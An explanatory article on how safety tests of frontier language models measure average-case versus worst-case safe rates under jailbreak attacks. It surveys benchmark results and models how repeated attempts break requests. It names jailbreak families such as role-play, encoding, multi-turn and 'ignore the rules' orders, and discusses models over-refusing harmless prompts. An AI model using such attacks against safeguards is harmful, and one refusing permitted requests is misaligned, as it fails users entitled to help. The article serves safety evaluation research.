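# Worst-case and average-case safety testing of frontier multimodal models

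## What do average-case and worst-case safety rates measure?

A safety test of an AI model measures how often the model produces harmful material when someone asks for it. Frontier models are the most capable systems available at a given time. They answer in text, many also take images as input, and some generate images. Because such a model could help a user commit fraud or build a weapon, developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and using filters to block requests or answers.

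Testers report how well the safeguards hold as a percentage, which can be either an average-case or a worst-case rate. The average-case rate is the share of all responses that are safe. The worst-case rate is the share of harmful requests on which the model stays safe under every attack the testers try. A model can do very well on the first measure and very badly on the second.

### How a safety test runs

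Testers start with a list of harmful requests, such as a request for help with a phishing website. They send each one to the model and any safeguards around it. A judge then labels each response safe or harmful. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier, or another language model following written instructions. The safe rate is the share of responses the judge labels safe.

A recent example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. It tested eight open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories. The judge, a group of language models calibrated against human labels, gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much usable help it gives. Rules for each hazard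 category turn these scores into one verdict. The benchmark needs two scales because a response can condemn an act and still explain how to carry it out.

A clear refusal counts as safe under these rules and in all the rates defined below, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe" and advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of requests that bear on national security and public safety, checks for excessive refusal more directly. It pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic and counts how many of the harmless ones a model refuses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of only 12.96 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 74.39 and refused about 0.5% of them. Both models have long been superseded.

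### Plain requests and disguised ones

In a benchmark evaluation, testers send a fixed set of harmful or sensitive prompts, normally once each. The result measures how the model responds when people ask outright. In an adversarial evaluation, testers use altered prompts, commonly called jailbreaks, to get past the safeguards, for instance by wrapping a request in a role-play or encoding it.

Maple and colleagues tested eight models on the same requests, both plain and under attack. The safe rate fell from 88.92% on the plain requests to 81.35% under attack, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap. Both rates are averages over responses. Three of the eight models scored safer under attack than on plain requests. Real robustness could explain this, but so could failures to parse the disguised prompts, refusals triggered by the disguise rather than the harmful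 content, or quirks in how the judge scored responses.

The 88.92% figure for plain requests is not an estimate of how these models treat harmful requests in general. The testers kept only requests that had drawn a harmful response from at least two of twelve models in a screening round, and among those they favoured the ones that most models handled safely.

Attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack is a prompt written in advance and sent unchanged to every model. The Fortress prompts, which human experts wrote, are static, and Scale AI reports an average risk score over them but no worst case. An adaptive attack changes in response to the tested model's answers. For example, a program might rephrase a refused request and try again.

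Static tests are inexpensive to run and repeatable, and every model faces the same prompts. But developers can train against published prompts, which raises the score without making the model any safer against other attacks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes the trade-off in measurement. Fixed sets of prompts allow comparison, but scores cluster near the top or bottom of the scale and no longer distinguish the models. A search for failures adapts to the model, but the failures it finds are often specific to that model and hard to place on a common scale.

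Tests can also be single-turn, with one message and one response, or multi-turn, with several messages in one conversation. Adaptive attacks are often multi-turn, though an attacker can start a new conversation for each version of a prompt.

All these choices belong to the threat model, which specifies who attacks, with what access and skill, and with how many attempts. The attacker in the MLCommons test sends one prompt, sees one response and cannot adjust the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the threat model part of the definition of the rate. It treats a published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that depends on what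 counts as success, which harmful goals are in scope and what the attacker may do. It likens comparing two rates that differ on these points to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

### Three rates from one grid

Suppose testers apply each of K attacks to each of N harmful requests. Let s(i, k) be 1 if the judge labels the response to request i under attack k safe, and 0 if harmful. Let s(i, 0) be the same score for the response to the plain request. The sums and the minimum over k below run from 1 to K.

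- Benchmark safe rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ s(i, 0). This is the share of plain requests with a safe response.
- Attacked average = (1/NK) × Σᵢ Σₖ s(i, k). This is the share of safe responses among all N × K responses to attacks.
- Worst-case safe rate = (1/N) × Σᵢ minₖ s(i, k). This is the share of requests on which all K responses are safe.

The minimum in the last formula equals 1 only if the model resists every attack on that request, and a single harmful response makes it 0.

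Here is an invented test with three requests and four attacks.

| | Plain | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Safe under all four attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A | safe | safe | harmful | safe | safe | no |
| Request B | safe | safe | safe | safe | harmful | no |
| Request C | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | yes |

The same model has three different safe rates. Its benchmark safe rate is 3 out of 3, or 100%. Ten of its twelve responses to attacks are safe, so its average safe rate under attack is 83%. Only request C gets a safe response under all four attacks, so the worst-case safe rate is 1 out of 3, or 33%.

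The average does not determine the worst case either. If both harmful responses were in the row of request A, the attacked average would still be 83%, but the worst-case safe rate would double to 67%. When one judge labels the whole grid, the worst-case safe rate can never exceed the attacked average, but it can be far lower, because one harmful response per request is enough to bring it to zero. A worst-case safe rate of 0% is therefore compatible with an attacked average of 75% when there are four attacks per request, and 96.7% when there are 30. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 attacks on each of 100 requests for text models, though with different judges for the two rates.

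Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a safe rate, and this term is also ambiguous because successes can be counted per attempt or per request. In the grid, attacks succeed on 2 of 12 attempts (17%) but on 2 of 3 requests (67%). The first figure is 100% minus the attacked average, and the second is 100% minus the worst-case safe rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term sounds like a share of attacks, whereas published rates reflect the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves. Studies also differ in how many tries they allow per goal. One may draw a single response for each request, while another counts a success if any of K responses is harmful, so a paper can raise its attack success rate by allowing more tries.

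The worst-case safe rate also doesn't distinguish one attack that works on everything from many narrow attacks that each work on a few requests. Either can produce a rate of 0%. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a single reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain, needs no further skill to use it again. In a grid, a universal jailbreak would appear as a column full of harmful responses. Testers need the safe rate for each attack separately to detect one. In the invented grid, the lowest of these rates is 67%, for attacks 2 and 4, so none of the attacks is universal.

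Finally, each entry in a grid like this usually records a single response. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that each model passes each prompt, using 40 trials per pair. With only one trial per entry, a second run could give somewhat different rates.

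### The origin in image classifiers, and what "worst case" leaves out

The worst-case rate predates chatbots and comes from research on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels very slightly, and researchers wanted to know how many pictures in a test set were safe from such attacks.

Carlini and colleagues explain why random testing cannot establish worst-case safety. Testers can often estimate average performance by taking the mean of a few hundred or a few thousand samples. But if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so testers will probably be unable to tell it from a system that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure may still find it. Testers usually can't compute the true worst case, so they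 approximate it with the strongest attacks they have.

Papers that tested several attacks used to list an error rate for each, and sometimes took the highest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, showed that this can greatly understate the error rate against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. Suppose there are 100 pictures and 100 attacks, and each attack fools the classifier on a different single picture. Every attack has an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who can choose among them fools the classifier on every picture. Goodfellow proposed attack bundling, which picks the most damaging attack for each picture before averaging. Carlini and colleagues included the same rule in their checklist. The worst-case safe rate given above uses the same formula, with a safe response in place of a correct label.

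Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, turned the rule into a standard tool called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. They applied it to 49 published classifiers with no random component. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

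One of these classifiers, a real counterpart to the invented grid, labelled 79.28% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy under each of the four attacks alone was 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, a mean of 43.0%. The third attack had no effect on accuracy. Under the ensemble, accuracy was 18.50%, though the original paper had claimed 52.4%. Most of the gap between the average (43.0%) and the worst case (18.50%) comes from weak attacks that raise the average. For all 46 classifiers in the ensemble paper's main table, the ensemble result is within 2.2 percentage points of the result for the strongest single attack. The scattered failures that Goodfellow warned of were possible but rare among these classifiers. Language models may not show the same pattern.

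"Worst case" in all this work means the worst of the attacks that testers tried. A successful attack shows that the model can fail on that request, but if every attack fails, an untried one might still succeed. The worst-case safe rate is therefore an upper bound on true worst-case safety if the judge is right, though a judge that mislabels safe responses as harmful can push the measured rate below the true one. Adding another attack to the suite can lower the worst-case safe rate or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. The attacked average can rise. For example, adding a fifth attack that fails on all three requests in the invented grid raises the attacked average from 83% to 87%, while the worst-case safe rate stays at 33%.

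How close the bound is to the true value depends more on the quality of the attacks than on their number. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack. Carlini and colleagues hold that testing a defence only with attacks that ignore it is of very limited use. They call an attack adaptive if its designer tailored it to the defence, which is a broader definition than one covering only attacks that react to the model's answers.

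The worst-case safe rate can also overstate the risk from a particular attacker. It assumes, as Goodfellow notes about bundling, that the attacker can try many attacks on one target and keep whichever works. An attacker may not have time to do that, and a provider may ban an account that seems to be trying many attacks. A ban doesn't stop someone attacking an open-weight model, since they can run every attempt on a private copy.

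## How large is the gap for text models?

In January 2026, four leading models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI gave safe responses to between 67% and 92% of benchmark prompts, but each resisted every attack on at most 6% of harmful requests. Ma and colleagues at Fudan University and partner institutions measured both rates for their safety report. Newer models have since superseded all four. By July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

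MLCommons, the consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described above, sends each model the same requests with and without attacks. It found a smaller drop, about 20 percentage points in October 2025 and 8 in October 2026. But these figures are averages over attacks, and the tests exclude attacks that adapt over several messages.

### Five benchmarks

Ma and colleagues took their benchmark prompts from five published sets. ALERT covers 14 risk categories with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Flames tests in Chinese whether a model's answers respect accepted values, with an emphasis on jailbreak-style prompts. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT contain requests that a model should refuse.

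On BBQ, a response counts as safe if it chooses the option that the benchmark defines as correct. On the other four sets, the open classifier Qwen3Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, and it can label a refusal as safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses. The last row is a macro average, which gives each benchmark equal weight.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast |
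|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 92.00 | 86.00 | 90.00 | 79.00 |
| Flames | 79.00 | 74.00 | 77.00 | 65.00 |
| BBQ | 98.00 | 99.00 | 45.00 | 70.00 |
| SORRY-Bench | 92.27 | 87.95 | 92.27 | 60.68 |
| StrongREJECT | 96.67 | 93.33 | 96.67 | 58.33 |
| Macro average | 91.59 | 88.06 | 80.19 | 66.60 |

BBQ lowers Qwen3-VL's average considerably. Without that benchmark, the average would rise to 89.0%, just behind GPT-5.2 at 90.0% and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 85.3%. BBQ measures bias in answering questions, while the attack test consists of requests for illicit help. On harmful requests alone, Qwen3-VL therefore starts higher than its published average suggests, and falls further under attack.

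The StrongREJECT scores are probably based on fewer prompts than stated. Ma and colleagues list 331 prompts tested from a benchmark of 313, which must be a mistake, but the scores don't match either number if each prompt counts once. They match a set of 60 prompts, with 58, 56, 58 and 35 safe responses. In that case, one response changes a model's score by 1.7 points.

### Thirty attacks on a hundred requests

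For the adversarial evaluation, Ma and colleagues collected 100 harmful requests and applied 30 attacks to each. All the attacks are black-box, meaning that the attacker sees the model's answers but has no access to its internal workings. They belong to ten families:

- multi-turn dialogue
- in-context injection, such as a made-up conversation history
- encoding and ciphers
- manipulation of individual words or characters
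- role-play and personas
- wrapping a request in program code
- prompt rewriting
- moving a request into another scenario
- disguising the reasoning behind a request
- switching language

The next table compares the results with the benchmark averages, in percent. The attacked average is based on Qwen3Guard's labels. The worst-3 rate is like the worst-case safe rate but counts only the three most effective attacks.

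| Model | Benchmark average | Attacked average | Worst-3 rate | Worst-case safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 37 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 29 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 27 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 35 | 4 |

The gap between the benchmark average and the worst case is 86 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 80 for Qwen3-VL and 63 for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 drops 37 points from the benchmark average to the attacked average, and another 48 from there to the worst case. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL drop more in the first step, about 47 points each. Their attacked averages are already low, which leaves less room for a further drop to the worst case.

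In Croce and Hein's tests of image classifiers, the strongest single attack caused nearly all the failures. The worst-3 column suggests that language models are different. GPT-5.2 resisted the three most effective attacks on 37 of the 100 requests but all 30 on only 6, so 31 requests succeeded only with attacks outside the top three. For the other models, that number is between 27 and 31. Some of this difference is expected because the attacker gets thirty tries instead of three. Still, a tester who ran only the three most effective attacks would have reported a worst-case rate of about 30%.

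Which attacks worked also matters for judging the threat. Ma and colleagues found that fixed templates, including role-play and persona prompts, had limited success overall, while adaptive multi-turn attacks worked consistently across the models. Adaptive attacks take a lot of computing, so the worst-case rates partly reflect what an attacker with resources and patience can achieve. But Ma and colleagues were also surprised by how well attacks that needed little computing worked without optimised prompts.

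Qwen3Guard also recorded whether each response was a refusal. It classed 80.76% of GPT-5.2's responses to attacks as refusals but only 54.26% as safe, so at least 26.5% must have been classed as both refusals and unsafe. The corresponding minimum is 20.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 18.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8.7% for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues explain that a model can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content anyway. This does happen, but more than one in four responses seems high for GPT-5.2. The classifier may also have marked some harmless refusals as unsafe, in which case the averages under attack are too low.

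### Grok's ranking, and two versions of the report

Grok 4.1 Fast ranks last on the benchmarks by more than 13 points. Under attack, it ranks second, behind GPT-5.2, on all three measures in the table. Yet Ma and colleagues write in their summary that it ranks "last or near-last across all dimensions". They cite its average of 46.39% under attack as evidence, although Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL both scored lower.

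Gemini 3 Pro has a much higher benchmark average than Grok, but the attack results don't support that ranking. They don't show that Grok is robust either. Grok's score fell less because it started lower, and for 96 of the 100 requests, at least one attack worked.

The worst-case rates are too close to rank the models. If the 100 requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 13% for GPT-5.2's rate and 0% to about 4% for Qwen3-VL's. The ranking by average rate under attack is more reliable because each average comes from about 3,000 attempts, although those attempts reuse the same 100 requests.

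People who quote these results should also check which version they have. The original covered a fifth text model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.8, and named it in the title. Ma and colleagues dropped Doubao from the revised version, which is the source of the figures here. But they still mention "five target LLMs", and in a passage about Qwen3-VL they give attacked averages of 33.42% and 31.43% for "both models". The second figure is presumably Doubao's.

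The abstract contains a smaller error. It gives the worst-case safe rates as "below 6%", but GPT-5.2 scored exactly 6%, so this should read "at most 6%", as the results section implies.

### What changed besides the attacks

The attacks on GPT-5.2 may not explain all of the fall from 91.59% to 6%, because the benchmark and attack tests also used different requests, selected them differently and, for the worst-case rate, used different judges.

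The 100 requests in the attack test came from three collections, StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and from datasets published with particular attacks. Ma and colleagues don't report a safe rate for these requests in their plain form, so the results don't show how many, if any, would have drawn harmful responses without an attack.

StrongREJECT is the nearest thing to a common baseline because it supplied prompts to both tests. The drop from the StrongREJECT score to the attacked average is 42 points for GPT-5.2, 52 for Gemini 3 Pro and 63 for Qwen3-VL, but only 12 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The choice of baseline changes the gap considerably, since Grok's drop is 20 points when measured from the benchmark average. Even the StrongREJECT baseline isn't free of attack-like prompts, because one of the harmful responses that Ma and colleagues show from it answered a request already framed as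 role-play.

The selection of benchmark prompts, by contrast, probably narrowed the gap. For ALERT, Flames and BBQ, the testers used an open-source Qwen model to remove easy prompts, then drew 100 at random from the rest of each set. They did not filter SORRY-Bench or StrongREJECT this way. Harder prompts lower the benchmark averages, so the models would probably have scored higher on the full sets.

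The filter may also have lowered Qwen3-VL's scores, since prompts that are hard for one Qwen model could well be hard for another. That might partly explain its 45% on BBQ. But Qwen3-VL scored within two points of GPT-5.2 on ALERT and Flames, which went through the same filter.

Qwen3Guard labelled the responses behind the attacked average and most of the benchmark scores, but for the worst-3 and worst-case rates, Ma and colleagues used whichever judge each attack's inventors had used. Some of these judges are language models or trained classifiers. Others look only for set refusal phrases, so they can count a vague, harmless answer as a successful attack. One such verdict among 30 marks the whole request as unsafe. The fall from attacked average to worst case, 48 points for GPT-5.2, therefore reflects both a different way of counting and a change of judges, and the published figures don't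 separate the two effects.

### The same requests with and without attacks

The MLCommons benchmark avoids most of these problems because the plain and disguised prompts make the same requests and the same judge scores the responses. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes its first release, version 0.5. In that release, 39 open-weight text models received 1,200 requests from twelve hazard categories, first in plain form and then disguised with each of 19 attack tactics. The original requests were in English, though some attacks translated them into other languages, and each attack was a single message.

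The same release included a small trial with five models that accept images. Each of its 400 prompts combines a picture with a short question or statement of intent, and the danger is apparent only from the two together. For example, one pairs a photograph of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?". The testers tried only two tactics on these prompts.

Maple and colleagues' version 1.0 covers only text. The previous section gives its overall result, and the table shows the results of all three tests. Clear refusals count as safe, and each result under attack is an average over attack tactics.

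| | October 2025, text | October 2025, image and text | October 2026, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 39 | 5 | 8 |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 400 | 264 |
| Attacks | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| Safe rate, plain (%) | 79.89 | 83.25 | 88.92 |
| Safe rate, attacked (%) | 60.07 | 57.98 | 81.35 |
| Gap (points) | 19.8 | 25.3 | 7.6 |

In the 2025 text test, the attacks lowered every model's score. MLCommons also grades each model from Poor to Excellent, based mainly on how its rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference model. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade than on plain requests, and six of these dropped two grades. MLCommons did not name the models.

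The larger gap for image inputs is weak evidence that images make models easier to attack. One of the two tactics always produced a harmful response from one model and never from another. The other lowered the safe rate of all five models by 3 to 20 points. With so few models and tactics, replacing one model or tactic could change the average a lot. The image prompts also differ in kind from the text requests, so the difference between the 25-point and 20-point gaps doesn't isolate the effect of adding an image. Goel and colleagues present the image tests as a check that the method works for images.

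### Why the gap shrank in 2026

Maple and colleagues warn against taking the fall from 19.8 to 7.6 points in a year as evidence that models had become much harder to attack, because the two releases used different models, requests, attacks and judges.

Model size accounts for much of the change. Three of the eight models in the 2026 test, Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are in the benchmark's "Accessible" class, which has a limit of 31 billion parameters. Their average gap was about 21 points, close to the 2025 result. Since the overall gap was 7.6 points, the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, did better under attack than on plain requests, and GPT-OSS 120B lost only 3.3 points.

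The small models may look somewhat worse than they are. Maple and colleagues tuned the settings for each attack on three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, which also helped write the prompts for one of the attacks. They kept Qwen in the test but acknowledge that its gap may be too high. With only three small models, one inflated result would noticeably raise the average.

Weak attacks also lower the average. In the 2026 test, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that impose a structure on the request or answer did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encoding tricks and direct orders to ignore the rules, succeeded 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, only slightly more often than plain requests, at 11.08%. If MLCommons had used only role-play and template attacks, the gap would have been about 25 points. Goel and colleagues also found in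 2025 that including less effective tactics dampens the impact of the few strong ones.

MLCommons found that role-play and templates succeeded, while Ma and colleagues found such attacks fairly weak. These findings could both be right, because Ma and colleagues were comparing the attacks with adaptive multi-turn ones, which MLCommons did not run, and three of the four models they tested were proprietary.

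Judge errors make all these figures less precise. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as harmful. The false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark itself, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses there would have rated at least 37.9% of all responses unsafe, and it rated only 18.65% unsafe under attack. The published figures don't show how much lower the rate was. With a more accurate judge, the 7.6-point gap could be noticeably larger or smaller.

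### Comparing the two sets of tests

The MLCommons gap corresponds to the drop from benchmark average to attacked average in Ma and colleagues' tests, which was between 20 and 47 points. The 2025 result of 19.8 points is at the low end of that range, and the 2026 result is well below it. The MLCommons gap does not measure the further drop to the worst case.

The choice of attacks probably explains part of the difference. An attacker who can send only one message can't use the adaptive conversations that Ma and colleagues found most reliable. When Cisco tested Gemini 3 Pro, attacks succeeded 18.10% of the time with a single message and 73.35% of the time over several. Some of the rest may come from differences between the models and between the requests in Ma and colleagues' two tests.

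Neither MLCommons release reports a worst-case safe rate. The 2025 data would allow one, since the testers recorded a verdict for every combination of model, request and tactic. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any harmful response to a disguised request could mean nearly the same level of risk. They left this out of the grades because they wanted to measure how far known attacks weaken a model's safeguards. A worst-case rate from their data would have a paired baseline, which Ma and colleagues' figures lack.

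## How much of the gap comes from counting the worst of many attempts?

Counting the worst of many attempts accounts for a large part of the gap, though the exact share can't be calculated from the published figures. An attacker who gets thirty tries at a request will often succeed where a single try would fail, even if none of the tries is cleverer than asking outright. For GPT-5.2, 48 of the 86 points between the benchmark average and the worst case come from the last step, when testers stop averaging over attacks and count the worst result for each request. How far a model's rate falls at that step depends on how unevenly it defends different requests.

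### Thirty tries, none stronger than a plain request

If each attempt independently gets a safe response with probability q, the chance that all N responses are safe is q^N. Using GPT-5.2's benchmark average of 91.59% as q, the chance of 30 safe responses is 0.9159^30, or 7.2%. In the test by Ma and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted all 30 attacks on 6% of requests.

The table applies the formula to four of the text models in that test, with values in percent. It leaves out Doubao 1.8, which Ma and colleagues dropped from their revised report.

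| Model | Benchmark average | Predicted safe on all 30 tries | Measured worst-case safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 0.0005 | 4 |

The first three predictions are close partly by luck, because the formula leaves out the attacks altogether. For Grok, it is wrong by a factor of several thousand. Still, the arithmetic shows that a worst-case rate of 6% is not in itself evidence of strong attacks, because thirty independent tries with ordinary benchmark prompts could produce it.

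*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating plain requests can draw harmful responses from real models. The researchers sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. Each model answered every request once with its most likely response and then 10,000 more times with random sampling. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

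| Model | One response (%) | 10,000 responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Few attackers will send the same message 10,000 times, and judge errors add up over that many responses. But the requests never changed, so the rise can't be due to better attacks.

### Some requests hold far better than others

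The independence formula doesn't fit these results either. If every request to Llama-3.1-8B had a 1.6% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try, practically all of them would have drawn one within 10,000 tries, but 26% did not.

The assumption that each attempt has the same, independent chance of a safe response also fails for GPT-5.2 under attack. GPT-5.2 resisted 54.26% of attacks on average, so under that assumption its chance of resisting all 30 attacks on a given request would be 0.5426^30, or about 1 in 90 million. But it resisted all 30 on six of the 100 requests.

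Differences between the attacks can't explain this. If all requests were equally hard to break and only the attacks varied in strength, the expected share of requests that survive all 30 attacks would be the product of the 30 safe rates. That product can't exceed the average safe rate raised to the 30th power, so variation among attacks makes survivors even rarer. The requests must therefore differ, with GPT-5.2 resisting attacks on some far better than on others.

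The change of judge weakens this inference a little, because some of the attacks' original judges check only for refusal phrases and would count a response as safe if it refused and then gave harmful content. But even if GPT-5.2's refusal rate of 80.76% were its safe rate, only 0.2% of requests would withstand every attack if the attacks succeeded independently. For that figure to reach 6% under the same assumption, the original judges would have to have rated about 91% of all responses safe. Ma and colleagues don't report an average based on those judges' verdicts.

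### What each step of GPT-5.2's fall contains

The first 37 points, from the benchmark average to the attacked average, come from both the attacks and the change of requests. The remaining 48, from the attacked average to the worst case, come from both counting the worst of many attempts and the change of judges, with no new requests or stronger attacks.

The first step also includes some uncounted retries, because the grid treats an adaptive conversation as one attempt no matter how many times the attacker rephrases the request. Part of the apparent increase in attack strength therefore comes from trying more times.

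The split also depends on the order of the steps. Testers could send each plain request 30 times, record the worst response, and then add the attacks. If the attempts were independent, repetition alone would lower GPT-5.2's score from 91.59% to 7%, and the attacks would account for only one more point. The real drop from repetition would be smaller because plain requests also vary in difficulty, but measuring it would require repeated runs of the plain prompts, which Ma and colleagues don't report. The 48 points are best read as the extra drop from counting the worst result once the attacks are in use.

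### Why the spread matters more than the average

Two models that each respond safely to 99% of requests on one try can differ widely after 100 tries per request. If one model has a 1% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, it will have responded safely every time to 37% of requests. If the other always fails on the same 1% of requests and never on the rest, that figure stays at 99% no matter how many tries are made.

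Real models fall between these extremes. The table adds an intermediate case, in which most requests have a failure probability near zero and a few have a much higher one. All three models fail on 1% of single attempts.

| How failure is spread over requests | Unbroken after 1 try (%) | 30 tries (%) | 100 tries (%) | 1,000 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 99 | 74 | 37 | 0.004 |
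| Very uneven (beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 99 | 87 | 78 | 63 |
| Certain on 1% of requests, zero on the rest | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Putting an average failure rate into the many-attempts formula therefore overestimates an attacker's success whenever failure rates differ between requests. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at reasoning problems, derives this from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions.

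The spread of success probabilities across prompts can change while the average stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words. The average success rate on one attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied. At a very low temperature, a model gives nearly the same response each time, so trying again gains little. Two temperatures with the same one-attempt success rate can therefore have considerably different success rates after many attempts.

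The intermediate case in the table uses the beta distribution, a standard way to describe how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. The beta distribution gives each value of p a weight proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers that set its shape. The average of p is α/(α+β). If attempts on the same request are independent once p is fixed, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

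Γ(α+β) × Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α+β+N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N this is approximately

[Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by the same factor, 10^(−α). If α is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth of those requests still unbroken. If α is 0.1, they leave about 79%.

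This happens because, after N attempts, nearly all requests with a per-attempt success probability p well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, so those that have never succeeded mostly have p below about 1/N. The power law describes how quickly this remaining group shrinks as N grows. A small α means that many requests have success probabilities very close to zero and still fail after many attempts.

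For GPT-5.2, suppose each request's chance of breaking follows a beta distribution with α of about 0.78 and β of about 0.93. This reproduces both the model's average score of 54% under attack and the 6% of requests that survived all 30 attacks. Under that distribution, requests range from almost unbreakable to almost certain to break, with many in between. This description is rough because it mixes results from different judges and treats 30 different attacks as repeats of one.

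In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) investigated why two unrelated studies of repeated attempts, one on mathematics problems and the other on jailbreaks, had both found power laws. This was puzzling because, if each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1−p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They reanalysed the data, including 159 HarmBench requests that the jailbreak study had put to versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. Each request followed an exponential curve, but the average across requests followed a power law because a few requests with tiny success probabilities dominated it after many attempts.

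They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law if and only if the weight given to small values of p follows one near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, but it fits the theory. Every request to it broke within the attempts allowed, so it had no group of very resistant requests, and its unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

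If the spread determines the decline, testers can estimate the spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest of the decline. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, using the 159 HarmBench requests. They tested twelve combinations of three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each combination, they made 100 attempts per request, fitted a beta distribution to the number of successes, and predicted the share of requests that would break within 1,000 attempts.

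The paper's preferred formula, the beta method, multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α to estimate the share still unbroken after N. Its predictions missed the measured share by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate at face value. The simpler method does badly because it assigns a success probability of zero to any request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never break. In one condition on GPT-4.1-mini, 92.6% of requests broke within 1,000 attempts, while the beta method predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

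The beta method still underestimated risk in nine of the twelve conditions, predicting a share of broken requests up to six points below what testers found. Feng and colleagues also describe a small α as a sign that risk grows quickly with more attempts, but under their formula a small α means that risk grows slowly.

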